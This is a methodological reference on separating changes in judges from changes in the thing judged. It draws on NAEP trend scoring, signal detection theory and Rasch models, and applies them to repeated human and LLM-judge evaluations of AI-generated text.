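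Forced choice removes this problem. Each pair contains one AI text and one human text, however many models the evaluator adds, so readers don't need to estimate how common AI texts are. They must know this rule, and the order of the two texts must be random. If the AI text came first in 80% of the pairs, readers could learn to favour the answer "first", just as they learn to favour a common target.

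The other texts in the test can still affect sensitivity. Readers who see many pairs from a long-winded model may learn to look for length, and then misjudge a model that writes briefly. They may also pay less attention if the two texts in most pairs seem impossible to tell apart. Because forced choice removes the criterion, it can't show how often people would take a single AI text for human in everyday life. To estimate that, an evaluator has to show texts one at a time, in a mix close to what readers normally see.

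## School examinations: checking this year's scorers on last year's answers

Examiners have known since at least 1890 that marks depend partly on who gives them. Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, describes a 1961 experiment in which 53 readers scored the same 300 essays, and 94% of the essays received at least seven different scores. Examinations that report trends have a further problem, which AI evaluators share. If marks are higher than they were four years ago, this year's pupils may know more, or the scorers may have become more generous.

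The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of US pupils every few years. To distinguish changes in pupils' performance from changes in scoring, it has its current scorers also mark answers from an earlier assessment. This is called *trend scoring*, and the old answers are anchors.

### How trend scoring works

A computer scores the multiple-choice questions, and people score the written answers. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs NAEP, reports that 128 scorers marked about 2.1 million mathematics answers in 2022, roughly 16,000 each. Scorers see one answer at a time on a screen and can't look up the pupil's other answers.

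Scorers learn the scoring guide for one question and mark every answer to it before moving on to the next. For the more complex questions, they must first pass a test on 10 to 12 answers that experts have already scored. According to NCES's *Qualifying Sets*, they must match the experts' score exactly 90% of the time if the question has two possible scores, 80% if it has three, and 70% if it has four or more.

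NCES's *NAEP Item Scoring Process* requires scorers to meet the criteria for trend scoring, in which they score old answers, before they start on the current year's answers. They must also keep meeting those criteria while they work. A single check at the start would miss scorers who gradually drifted from the old standard.

Supervisors compare the new scores with the old ones in two ways. To see whether the average has moved, they calculate

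D̄ = average new score − average old score

t = D̄ / (s / √N)

where s is the standard deviation of the individual differences and N is the number of answers. Suppose 500 old answers averaged 1.50 points originally and average 1.54 now, and s is 0.5. The standard error is 0.022, so t is 1.8.

That would have been enough to stop scoring. NCES's *t statistics*, a page last updated in 2009, gives an acceptable range of −1.5 to 1.5. When t fell outside it, scorers had to stop until the trainer and the supervisor agreed on a remedy, usually a discussion of particular answers or retraining. This rule catches smaller shifts than the usual limit of 1.96, but with many answers it raises a false alarm about 15% of the time, compared with 5% for the usual limit.

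Supervisors also check how often the old and new scores match exactly. Two scorers in the same year don't always agree, so NCES uses their rate of agreement as the benchmark. Agreement across years should be within 8% of that rate for questions with two or three possible scores, and within 10% for questions with four to six. If pairs of scorers in 2019 agreed on 90% of answers to a question in the first group, scorers in 2022 should match the 2019 scores on at least about 82%. Supervisors also use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and should be above 0.7 for the first group of questions and above 0.6 for the second.

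In 2020, scorers marked answers that nine-year-olds had written in 2012 to three reading questions, 1,000 answers for each. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* reports that the new scores matched the original ones in 77%, 93% and 83% of cases, with kappas of 0.66, 0.86 and 0.69. These kappas passed the test for questions with four or five possible scores, as all three had. NAEP also needs the t statistic, because agreement rates don't show whether scores rose or fell. If the 23% of scores that changed on one question had all gone down, the average would have fallen by at least 0.23 points.

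Scorers who can't meet the standard are taken off that question or off the project. If the scoring of a question has drifted too far to correct, analysts may have to treat each year's version as a separate question, or drop the question.

### Choosing which old answers to score again

Examiners often re-mark equal numbers of answers at each score level, because a random sample might contain very few answers with a rare score. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) show in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that this sampling method can make scorers appear to have drifted when they have not changed.

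In a hypothetical example, 80% of pupils correctly answer a question scored 0 or 1, and every scorer, in every year, gives the wrong score 10% of the time. Many of the 0s are mistakes because there are so many correct answers to misjudge. New scorers award a point to 35% of the answers that originally got a 0 and take the point away from only 12% of those that got a 1. With 250 answers of each kind, the average rises from 0.50 to 0.61 and t is about 5, so a supervisor would conclude that the scorers had become much more lenient. In a sample that kept the original proportions, the average would have stayed at 0.74.

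*Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (2023) points out that the rate of exact agreement also depends on how the sample is selected. In this example, the rate is 82% for the proportional sample and 77% for the balanced one.

AI evaluators could easily make the same mistake. If a laboratory kept the AI texts that fooled readers in year one, some of those texts would have fooled them by luck. The same readers would catch more of the texts in year two and would seem to have become more suspicious.

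Donoghue and Sgammato recommend a comparison that does not depend on how the old answers were selected, using answers that two people scored in the original year. If the second scorer that year also gave a point to 35% of the answers that the first had marked 0, then 35% is the normal rate and the new scorers haven't drifted. In simulations, tests based on this comparison raised a false alarm about 2% of the time or less, however the old answers had been chosen. They detected changes in severity well, but with small samples they rarely detected when scorers had only become better or worse at telling good answers from poor ones. The same comparison works for two versions of an automatic scorer, so it could also help evaluators who use language models as judges.

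### Separating pupils from scorers

Trend scoring is mainly an alarm. To estimate how much of a change in scores came from the scorers, analysts can use the *many-facet Rasch model*, which Michael Linacre published in 1989. It predicts the odds that an answer gets a score of k rather than the score just below it:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = ability − item difficulty − scorer severity − step difficulty

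The step difficulty is included because the second point, say, may be harder to earn than the first. Otherwise the model resembles Bradley–Terry, with the pupil on one side and the question and the scorer together on the other. All the terms are in log-odds, so a scorer who is stricter by 0.4 lowers the expected score as much as a question that is harder by 0.4.

To allow for drift, one adds a term for time:

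log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = ability − item difficulty − scorer severity − change in severity since year one − step difficulty

Suppose a question is worth up to 2 points and has step difficulties of −0.5 and +0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that all pupils in a cohort have the same ability, and that ability, item difficulty and scorer severity cancel out exactly in year one.

| | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Average |
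|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-one answers, scored in year one | 27.4% | 45.2% | 27.4% | 1.00 |
| Year-two answers, scored in year two | 17.6% | 43.3% | 39.1% | 1.22 |
| Year-one answers, scored again in year two | 17.6% | 43.3% | 39.1% | 1.22 |

In the first two rows, the new cohort seems to have done better. The log-odds of a 1 rather than a 0 rose from 0.5 to 0.9, and those of a 2 rather than a 1 rose from −0.5 to −0.1. Either a 0.4 rise in ability or a 0.4 fall in severity could explain both increases. Year one's answers show the same increases when marked again (third row). Those answers hadn't changed, so severity must have fallen by 0.4, which accounts for the cohort's entire apparent gain. If the old answers had averaged 1.11 on the second marking, severity would have fallen by only 0.2, and the other 0.2 would have been a real improvement.

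The model has no term for how well a scorer tells good answers from poor ones. A scorer who becomes careless shows up only indirectly, through scores that are unexpectedly high or low given the model's other estimates.

### Severity, accuracy and the middle of the scale

Researchers Edward Wolfe, Carol Myford and colleagues distinguish three ways scorers can drift over time. Scorers may become stricter or more lenient, become more or less accurate, or begin to avoid the highest and lowest scores.

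Park treats scoring as a signal detection task, which separates changes in a scorer's criteria from changes in sensitivity. On a scale from 1 to 4, the scorer has three criteria, one between each pair of neighbouring scores. A scorer who becomes stricter moves all three up, and one who starts to favour the middle scores moves the lowest down and the highest up. A scorer who becomes less accurate has lost sensitivity.

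In a made-up case, equal numbers of answers deserve each score, neighbouring levels lie 2 noise units apart, and the criteria start out exactly between them:

| Change in the scorer | Average score | Share of 1s and 4s | Correct scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 50% | 76% |
| Stricter: all criteria 0.5 higher | 2.32 | 50% | 72% |
| Retreat to the middle: outer criteria 0.5 further out | 2.50 | 38% | 73% |
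| Less accurate: noise up by a third | 2.50 | 51% | 66% |

A check on the average would catch only the stricter scorer. The scorer who makes the most mistakes gives the same average and almost the same spread of scores as before, so only a comparison with the correct scores reveals the problem. (If most answers deserved high scores, or most deserved low ones, the last two changes would shift the average somewhat as well.)

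In Park's simulations, changes in severity had little effect on how accurately a statistical model sorted essays into levels, while changes in sensitivity had more. This makes sense because a model can estimate a scorer's criteria and allow for them, but it can't recover differences the scorer never noticed between essays.

### How large the drift has been

Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises research published in 2019. Mathematics scoring stayed fairly stable from one administration to the next. Scorers became slightly stricter with short answers in English. They also became slightly stricter on some qualities of essays and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect on pupils' results was less than one point, on tests whose scales spanned 432 to 582 points.

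That is less than a quarter of one percent of the scale, although most pupils probably score within a much narrower band. Measurement Incorporated is a test-scoring company, so it has an interest in favorable results. The opposite shifts in essay scoring may also have partly cancelled each other out.

Individual scorers can vary much more than such totals suggest. In a study Park describes, 16 scorers marked the work of 8,285 primary-school pupils over seven days, and the same scorer's severity differed significantly from day to day. In other studies, training and feedback reduced such differences but did not remove them.

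*Generalizability theory* divides the variation in scores into parts that come from pupils, questions, scorers and their combinations, and predicts how much each part shrinks with more questions or scorers. If scorers' severities have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the average severity of a panel of nine has a standard deviation of 0.3/√9, or 0.1 points. Two such panels from the same pool would typically differ by about 0.14 points by chance. But the theory treats scorers as a sample from a stable pool, so these figures leave out any drift that the whole pool shares. Park reports that Harik and colleagues used this approach to adjust scores in an examination of clinical skills. Their estimates of each scorer's severity worked well for a month or two, but after five or six months the adjustment was useless or even harmful.

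### What connects one year to another

The Rasch model can separate a change in pupils' ability from a change in scorers' severity only if something links the two years. Without a link, adding 0.4 to every ability and every severity in year two would leave all the predicted scores the same. Answers scored in both years provide the link, because their quality is fixed. Scorers who work in both years provide a weaker link, since their severity may have drifted.

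Scorers within a year also need to mark some of the same essays. Suppose ten scorers mark 1,080 essays, with two scorers for each essay. In a balanced design, each of the 45 possible pairs shares 24 essays. A ring also works. The first scorer shares essays with the second, the second with the third, and so on back to the first, so any two scorers are connected, directly or through others. But if five scorers share essays only among themselves, and the other five do the same, there is no way to tell whether one group is stricter or had worse essays. The numbers of essays needn't be equal, although Park notes that estimates are less accurate for people who score few.

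Random assignment can sometimes replace common answers. Kim, Walker and McHale (2008), in *Comparisons Among Designs for Equating Constructed-Response Tests*, found that re-marking old answers and giving the tests to equivalent groups of pupils produced similar levels of error. In AI evaluation, a frozen model that answers a fresh random sample from the same set of questions serves much the same purpose as an equivalent group.

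Sometimes scores cannot be linked across years. NCES has no cross-year figures for the 2011 writing assessment because pupils took it on computers for the first time, so their scores could not be placed on the earlier scale. NCES decided not to publish the 2017 writing results after finding factors that might have distorted them.

### Where AI evaluation differs

A pupil's written answer and a stored AI text both stay the same, but an evaluator can't repeat an old Turing test because new interrogators would ask new questions.

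NAEP's scorers also have a guide that defines the right standard, and a supervisor can retrain anyone who departs from it. Chatbot Arena's voters have no guide or training, and most of them vote too rarely for anyone to estimate their severity. It is also unclear whether they should return to an earlier standard. If people now expect more from a chatbot, a developer may want to know that, whereas a school examiner wants to remove any change in the scorers' standard.

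The largest difference between school examinations and AI evaluation is probably how quickly the quality of the answers changes. Nine-year-olds' answers from 2012 and 2020 presumably cover much the same range of quality, so the old answers test scorers on the distinctions that matter for the new ones. New AI models can move beyond the range of older ones within a year or two. A shift in judges' threshold as large as the one on Arena would raise rejections of a mediocre answer from 50% to 61%, but rejections of a very poor one only from 90% to 94%. As old models fall further behind, their answers become less useful for detecting drift and are little guide to how people judge the best new models.

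## An evaluation design that separates judge change from model change

School examiners check whether their scorers have changed by having them mark old answers. AI evaluators can use the same idea to work out how much of a change in results comes from the judges and how much comes from the model. The division below, its regression setup and all the sample sizes are this reference's own derivations from standard signal detection theory.

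### Three cells out of four

Suppose a laboratory tests how well readers can tell a chatbot's texts from human ones, and repeats the test a year later with a newer version of the chatbot. The readers' sensitivity (d′) is 1.6 in the first year and 1.2 in the second. In the second year, the laboratory also shows readers the old chatbot's texts, alongside the same human texts as before, and finds a d′ of 2.1.

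| | Old outputs | New outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Old judges | 1.6 | impossible to measure |
| New judges | 2.1 | 1.2 |

One cell stays empty because the old judges could not read texts that did not exist yet. The other three are enough for this split:

total change = (new outputs − old outputs, both under new judges) + (new judges − old judges, both on old outputs)

−0.4 = (1.2 − 2.1) + (2.1 − 1.6) = −0.9 + 0.5

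The new version of the chatbot lowered d′ by 0.9, but the readers' improvement offset more than half of that, so the two headline results make the chatbot seem only slightly harder to recognise. In a test with pairs, its pass rate would have risen from 13% for the old version with the old readers to 20% for the new version with the new readers. The old version would have passed only 7% of the time with the new readers.

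The model change of −0.9 includes the effect of anything that makes the new outputs harder to judge. For instance, training a model on human approval can raise judges' error rates because it can reward answers that only seem right.

The estimates of judge drift and model change both depend on the score new judges give old outputs. If chance makes that score 0.1 too high, judge drift looks 0.1 higher and model change looks 0.1 lower, while the total change stays the same. Noise in that score therefore distorts both estimates, as the single control idea did in the surveys at Duke.

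### Yesterday's standard

The figure of −0.9 is the difference between the two chatbots for today's readers. To estimate the difference for last year's readers, the laboratory has to fill the empty cell by assuming how much the readers' year of experience helps them with the new texts.

| Assumed gain on the new texts | Old judges on new outputs | Model change by the old standard |
|---|---|---|
| the same as on the old texts (+0.5) | 0.7 | −0.9 |
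| the same in proportion (+31%) | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| none, because readers learned only the old version's habits | 1.2 | −0.4 |

The usual choice is to assume an equal gain, as in the top row. Chen and colleagues also assumed this when they used other models' pairs to correct Arena's votes. Here the conclusion that the chatbot became more human-like is more secure than any estimate of how much. That conclusion would be wrong only if readers had become worse at judging the new texts by more than 0.4 over the year, perhaps because they relied on an outdated clue.

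A third year lets the laboratory test the assumption that readers gain equally on all texts. Readers in years two and three both judge the texts from years one and two, so the laboratory can compare their gains on the two sets. If they gained 0.3 on the oldest texts and nothing on the others, the assumption is poor. Three years allow one such check, and four years allow three.

### What to store and what to show

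The laboratory should store the chatbot's texts, along with the prompts and settings that produced them. Chen and colleagues recommend stored texts as a stricter anchor than a frozen model.

The design also needs archived human texts of known origin in every cell of the table. A smaller set of new human texts shows whether human writing has changed. If today's readers call 20% of the archived human texts AI but 30% of the new ones, human writing has moved 0.32 units towards the AI end of the scale. The new chatbot's d′ of 1.2 against the archived texts would be 0.88 against current human writing.

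Anchors should vary in difficulty, because judges can't improve much on a text that nearly everyone already recognises. To keep lucky results out of the baseline, the laboratory can choose anchors using one random half of the year-one verdicts and calculate the baseline from the other half.

Adding the new texts to the old test would change the company in which readers see the old ones. To prevent this, the laboratory can divide the year-two readers at random:

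- One group repeats the year-one test exactly, with equal numbers of old AI texts and archived human texts.
- Another takes the same test with new AI texts in place of the old ones.
- A smaller group sees old and new AI texts mixed together, still with half of all texts by people.

If the mixed group judges the old texts differently from the group that repeats the original test, the new texts are affecting the verdicts. Nobody should learn which texts are anchors, and the practice items should stay the same.

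### Two questions for each pair

A voter on Arena who presses "both are bad" doesn't report which answer was better. Chen and colleagues suggest always asking for both a forced choice and a separate judgement of acceptability. Judges then give a preference for every pair, however strict they are, and their acceptability judgements show where their thresholds lie.

In authorship tests, it is useful to also ask readers how confident they are, because yes-or-no verdicts alone can't show whether the evidence curves differ in width. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* compared 11 datasets on visual detection. The ordinary d′ averaged 1.85, while a measure that used confidence ratings to account for unequal widths averaged 1.43. The gap was larger for people with stricter criteria.

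The left–right order of the two answers also needs balancing. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) describes judges at Microsoft's Bing who compared pages of search results side by side. Even experienced judges preferred a page about 2% more often when it appeared on the left. In a test with 1,000 untrained judges, 32% preferred a page with a glaring green background when it was on the left, and 21% when it was on the right.

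### Who judges, and when

A panel should contain both returning and first-time judges. Returning judges show how much the same people have changed, but the effect of practice may look like drift. The laboratory can also compare first-time judges with the judges from year one, since neither group had practice.

Familiarity may also affect returning judges' scores. At Bing, judges scored a page about half a point higher on a 100-point scale for each time they had already seen its website. Returning judges should therefore see some anchors that they judged in year one and some that only other people judged.

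Scores can depend on when judges work. In April 2021, one of Bing's quality scores fell by almost 1.5 points nearly overnight, about fifteen times its usual daily variation. Thomas and colleagues traced the fall to judges in a few countries, mostly ones where many people had just begun observing a religious festival. The score returned to normal when Bing collected more labels. Scores also varied with the hour, from almost 4 points below average at night to almost 3 above it during the day. These judges had training, regular audits and hourly pay, so casual volunteers may vary more.

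Thomas and colleagues advise releasing the work for all systems at the same time and having people judge some items in more than one batch. For a yearly comparison, each round should also run over several weeks, because a bad week in a short round would look like a year's drift.

### One equation for the whole table

A probit regression, which predicts yes-or-no verdicts on the z scale, can estimate every part of the split together:

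z(P) = b₀ + b₁·A + b₂·T + b₃·A·T + b₄·N + judge effects + text effect

P is the probability that a particular judge calls a particular text AI. A is +½ for AI texts and −½ for human texts. T is 0 in year one and 1 in year two. N is 1 for the new AI texts and 0 for everything else.

| Term | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | readiness to say "AI" in year one (−c) | 0 |
| b₁ | d′ for the old AI texts in year one | 1.6 |
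| b₂ | change in readiness to say "AI" | +0.2 |
| b₃ | judge drift in sensitivity | +0.5 |
| b₄ | model change | −0.9 |

With these values, a typical judge correctly identifies 79% of the old AI texts in year one. In year two, the judge identifies 89% of the old AI texts but only 64% of the new ones. The false-alarm rate for archived human texts barely changes, from 21% to 20%, because greater suspicion raises it and greater sensitivity lowers it. Someone who looked only at false alarms would conclude that the judges had stayed the same.

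The judge effects give each person their own criterion and sensitivity, and the text effect allows some texts to look more machine-like than others of the same kind. *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) describes this kind of model for research on how well people detect lies. In that model, the intercept is −c, the slope is d′, and an interaction shows how d′ differs between groups with different training. The equation above replaces the training groups with periods and adds a term for the new outputs.

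Their example also shows why the items matter. It uses synthetic data, modelled on a real experiment, in which 106 people each judge 40 videos of people lying or telling the truth. The 4,240 verdicts give a d′ of 0.00, with a 95% interval from −0.35 to 0.38. If the verdicts were independent, the interval would be only about ±0.08. Much of the extra uncertainty comes from differences between judges and from the small number of videos, a few of which may contain unusually good or bad liars.

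The same texts appear in both years, so the peculiarities of individual texts largely cancel out in the estimate of judge drift. They remain in the estimate of model change, which compares different texts, so 700 texts with one verdict each are much better for that estimate than 35 texts with 20 verdicts each.

When judges give graded confidence ratings, the regression should be ordinal. *Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia* uses an ordinal regression for a three-level rating, with a separate criterion for each of the two boundaries between levels. An overall difference between groups indicates different criteria, while one that depends on item type indicates different sensitivity. Periods can replace groups here too.

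Judge and text effects also put d′ from the regression on a different scale from d′ calculated from pooled rates. If each effect has a standard deviation of 0.5, a d′ of 1.6 in the regression corresponds to only 1.3 in the pooled rates, so evaluators should not compare figures from the two methods.

### How many verdicts it takes

The standard error of d′ depends on the two rates and on the number of verdicts behind each. *How to test for phasic modulation of neural and behavioural responses* gives the usual formula, due to Gourevitch and Galanter, which in this notation is

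SE = √[ H(1 − H) / (n_AI · φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) / (n_human · φ(z(F))²) ]

where φ is the height of the bell curve at that point. At a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20, with n verdicts on each kind of text, this comes to √(4.08/n). The difference between two independent d′ values has twice the variance. To detect a shift of size δ with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs

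n = 8.17 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

For a shift of 0.3, that is about 710 verdicts on AI texts and 710 on human texts in each period.

| Shift in d′ | Separate periods or groups: verdicts on AI texts, and as many on human texts | Same judges read old and new AI texts: verdicts on each AI set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 260 | 130 |
| 0.3 | 710 | 360 |
| 0.2 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 0.1 | 6,400 | 3,200 |

The right-hand column applies only to the model change. Measuring that change takes half as many verdicts per AI set because both sets share the same judges and human texts, so the false-alarm rate cancels out. But the judges must see old and new AI texts together, which may affect their verdicts.

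With separate groups, the laboratory needs 1,420 verdicts in year one and 2,840 in year two, not counting the mixed group or any new human texts. For a shift of 0.3, a forced-choice test would need about 930 pairs per period instead of 1,420 single texts. Judges would give fewer verdicts but read more, since each pair contains two texts.

When a judge's criterion strongly favors one response, more trials are needed to estimate d′ with the same precision. *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance* (Schwarz, 2021) compares two results, each from 14 signal trials and 14 noise trials. Ten hits and four false alarms give a d′ of 1.13 with a standard error of 0.50. Thirteen hits and nine false alarms give nearly the same d′, 1.10, but a standard error of 0.61. Reducing that error to 0.50 would take about 50% more trials.

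All of these numbers assume independent verdicts. Suppose instead that 71 judges each read ten AI and ten human texts in each period, and that their true sensitivities have a standard deviation of 0.5. With a different panel in each period, the chance of detecting a shift of 0.3 falls from 80% to about 60%. The laboratory could restore the 80% chance by using 115 judges per period, for a total of about 2,300 verdicts per period, or by asking each of the 71 judges for 52 verdicts instead of 20, for a total of about 3,700. If the same 71 people return and their sensitivities correlate at 0.8 between periods, the chance is about 75% with no extra verdicts.

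Differences in criterion affect d′ less, because a suspicious judge has both more hits and more false alarms. They have their full effect on pass rates and average ratings, as they did in Google's speech tests.

### Anchors that age, leak or disappear

If archived human texts mention only events before 2022 and a new chatbot's texts mention later ones, readers can sort them by date without recognising AI. The laboratory should give the new chatbot the old prompts and prefer subjects that are not tied to current events. It can check for remaining clues by asking a separate group to guess when each text was written. Style is harder to control, because a reader may well recognise the habits of a 2023 chatbot as old-fashioned. Learning to recognise those habits is a real change in the judge, but it may not carry over to judging newer models, which is one reason to use anchors from several models.

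Anchors can also leak into a model's training data or become familiar to judges. Laubrock used chat messages that students had written for the study and never published, so no language model could have been trained on them. But other researchers can't check the work with the same texts, because the students had not yet been asked for permission to publish. One compromise is to publish half of the anchors and keep the other half private. If verdicts on the two halves begin to diverge, the published half has probably leaked.

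Companies sometimes withdraw hosted models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 between two Turing tests. A withdrawal has little effect on a test of stored texts, but a Turing test needs a system that can still answer questions. An evaluator should therefore include at least one model with public weights and save the software and settings needed to run it. Even with the same model, a repeated Turing test will have different human witnesses.

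As models improve, old anchors become too easy, so each year's outputs should join the archive. Adding up only the year-to-year changes also accumulates their errors. If each yearly comparison has an independent standard error of 0.1, the total after ten years has a standard error of about 0.32. Keeping a few anchors in the test throughout allows a direct comparison between the first year and the last.

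### When the higher standard is the one that matters

A developer may object that a product has to meet people's current expectations. If users now need answers that work without corrections, it matters little that last year's users would have been satisfied. Chen and colleagues accept this and recommend reporting two measures, one based on current expectations and one based on a fixed standard.

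Suppose judges found 70% of an old model's stored answers acceptable last year and 60% this year, and they accept 72% of a new model's answers. The acceptance rate for the latest model rose only two points, from 70% to 72%, because the judges became stricter. On the z scale, their stricter standard lowered acceptance by 0.27 units and the new model raised it by 0.33. If their standard rose equally for both models, they would have accepted about 80% of the new answers by last year's standard. The 72% better predicts whether customers will be content, while comparing the 80% with last year's 70% estimates how much the developer has improved the model.

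The same choice arises when developers train models on old verdicts. Chen and colleagues point out that a label of "acceptable" from 2023 reflects a different standard from one given in 2024. Pooling the two could blur the target if developers want a fixed standard, but it could help if they want the model to follow what users now want.

### A frozen AI judge as a second instrument

If an evaluator saves a language model with public weights and its exact instructions, this AI judge can rate next year's outputs exactly as it would have rated them this year. Its ratings can't fill the empty cell of the table, though, because that cell is for ratings by last year's human readers, who can't be preserved in the same way.

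A frozen judge can also become less sensitive when the material changes. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to mathematics and general knowledge questions. On the mathematics questions, every judge trained on answers from older, weaker models did worse on answers from newer, stronger ones. Training on the newer answers consistently improved the results, so outdated training was part of the cause, though the newer answers may also have been harder to judge. An evaluator could mistake the judge's decline for a change in the models.

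Freezing a judge also preserves its biases. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that handle both images and text could change their preference when the answers swapped places, favour longer versions of the same answer and rate their own outputs more highly. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models from their own family. A constant bias still skews a comparison between models if their outputs differ in the feature that triggers it. If a new chatbot writes longer answers, a judge that favours length will report an improvement. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the preference for length differs between model families, so a correction that works for one judge may fail for another.

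The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the model. Laubrock had four commercial models judge German chat messages with five versions of a prompt. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written the AI messages, yet GPT-5.4 identified at most 7% of its own messages as AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Their confidence ratings were more informative than these verdicts. For Claude Opus 4.6, the ratings imply a sensitivity (d′) of 0.7 to 1.8, depending on the prompt.

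Further training on one kind of text may not help on others. When Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to one model's training, the model became better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries. But on the chat messages, it began to rate human texts as more machine-like than AI ones.

Before relying on an AI judge, an evaluator can test it in the way one tests an examination. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, model the probability that a judge gives an answer a score of at least k as

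P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the quality of the answer, α is how sharply the judge distinguishes good answers from poor ones, and the β's are the judge's thresholds. α and the β's correspond to sensitivity and criteria in signal detection theory. Choi and colleagues estimate both again after adding typing errors, line breaks or synonyms to the instructions. If such trivial edits change the judge's behaviour, the judge is unsuitable as a fixed reference.

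A hosted AI judge may change over time. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) considers a company whose AI judge continuously scores its product's answers and triggers an alarm when scores fall. Li sets aside answers that people have already scored and has the current AI judge score one of them at regular intervals. Changes in the product can't affect these stored answers, so a growing gap between the AI's scores and the human ones means the judge has changed. If this gap triggers an alarm before the product alarm or soon after it, the method attributes the problem to the judge.

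In Li's tests, the method made the right diagnosis in all 60 runs where the judge was switched from one version of Gemini to another. Stricter scoring instructions also set off the product alarm, but the method still identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. The company has to re-score the stored answers often enough to notice a changed judge in time.

Li also shows that repeating an ordinary test at the 5% level after every new score produced a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. An evaluator who tested human verdicts as they arrived and stopped at the first significant result would have the same problem. Evaluators can avoid it by fixing the dates of analysis in advance or, as Li did, by using a test designed for continuous monitoring.

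But the human scores on Li's stored answers were also collected at a particular time. Comparing the AI judge with them shows whether it still agrees with those original scores, but the same people might score the answers differently now. An AI judge therefore works best alongside a human panel. If both find the same direction of change between old and new outputs, the case for a model change is stronger. Their d′ values are not directly comparable, because each is in units of that judge's own noise. When there are only two or three AI judges, *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) advises estimating a separate effect for each one instead of treating them as a sample of all possible judges. This also limits the conclusions to those judges.

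### Reporting checklist

A report on a repeated evaluation should include:

- **Outputs:** the exact model versions, prompts, settings and dates, and the origin and year of the human texts.
- **Results for every cell:** hit and false-alarm rates with the number of verdicts behind them, or the equivalent choices and acceptability rates.
- **The empty cell:** the assumption behind any claim about an earlier standard, and how the result changes under other assumptions.
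- **Anchors:** how the evaluator chose them, the results for each one, and which of them are public or familiar to the judges.
- **The task:** the wording of the questions, the response options, any feedback, and every change to the interface or the scoring guidelines since the last round.
- **The mix:** the share of AI items, the other systems in the session, the practice items, and how the evaluator balanced the order and the left and right positions.
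- **Judges:** how the evaluator recruited them, how much they use AI, how many were returning, how many dropped out, and how many verdicts each one gave.
- **Timing:** when people judged the old and new outputs, and whether both sets were available at the same time.
- **Uncertainty:** standard errors that allow for repeated judges and texts, the smallest change the test could reliably detect, and the planned dates of analysis.
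- **Two measures of quality:** the result by today's standard and the result by the fixed one.
- **AI judges:** their versions and full instructions, their results on the anchors, and their verdicts separately from those of people.
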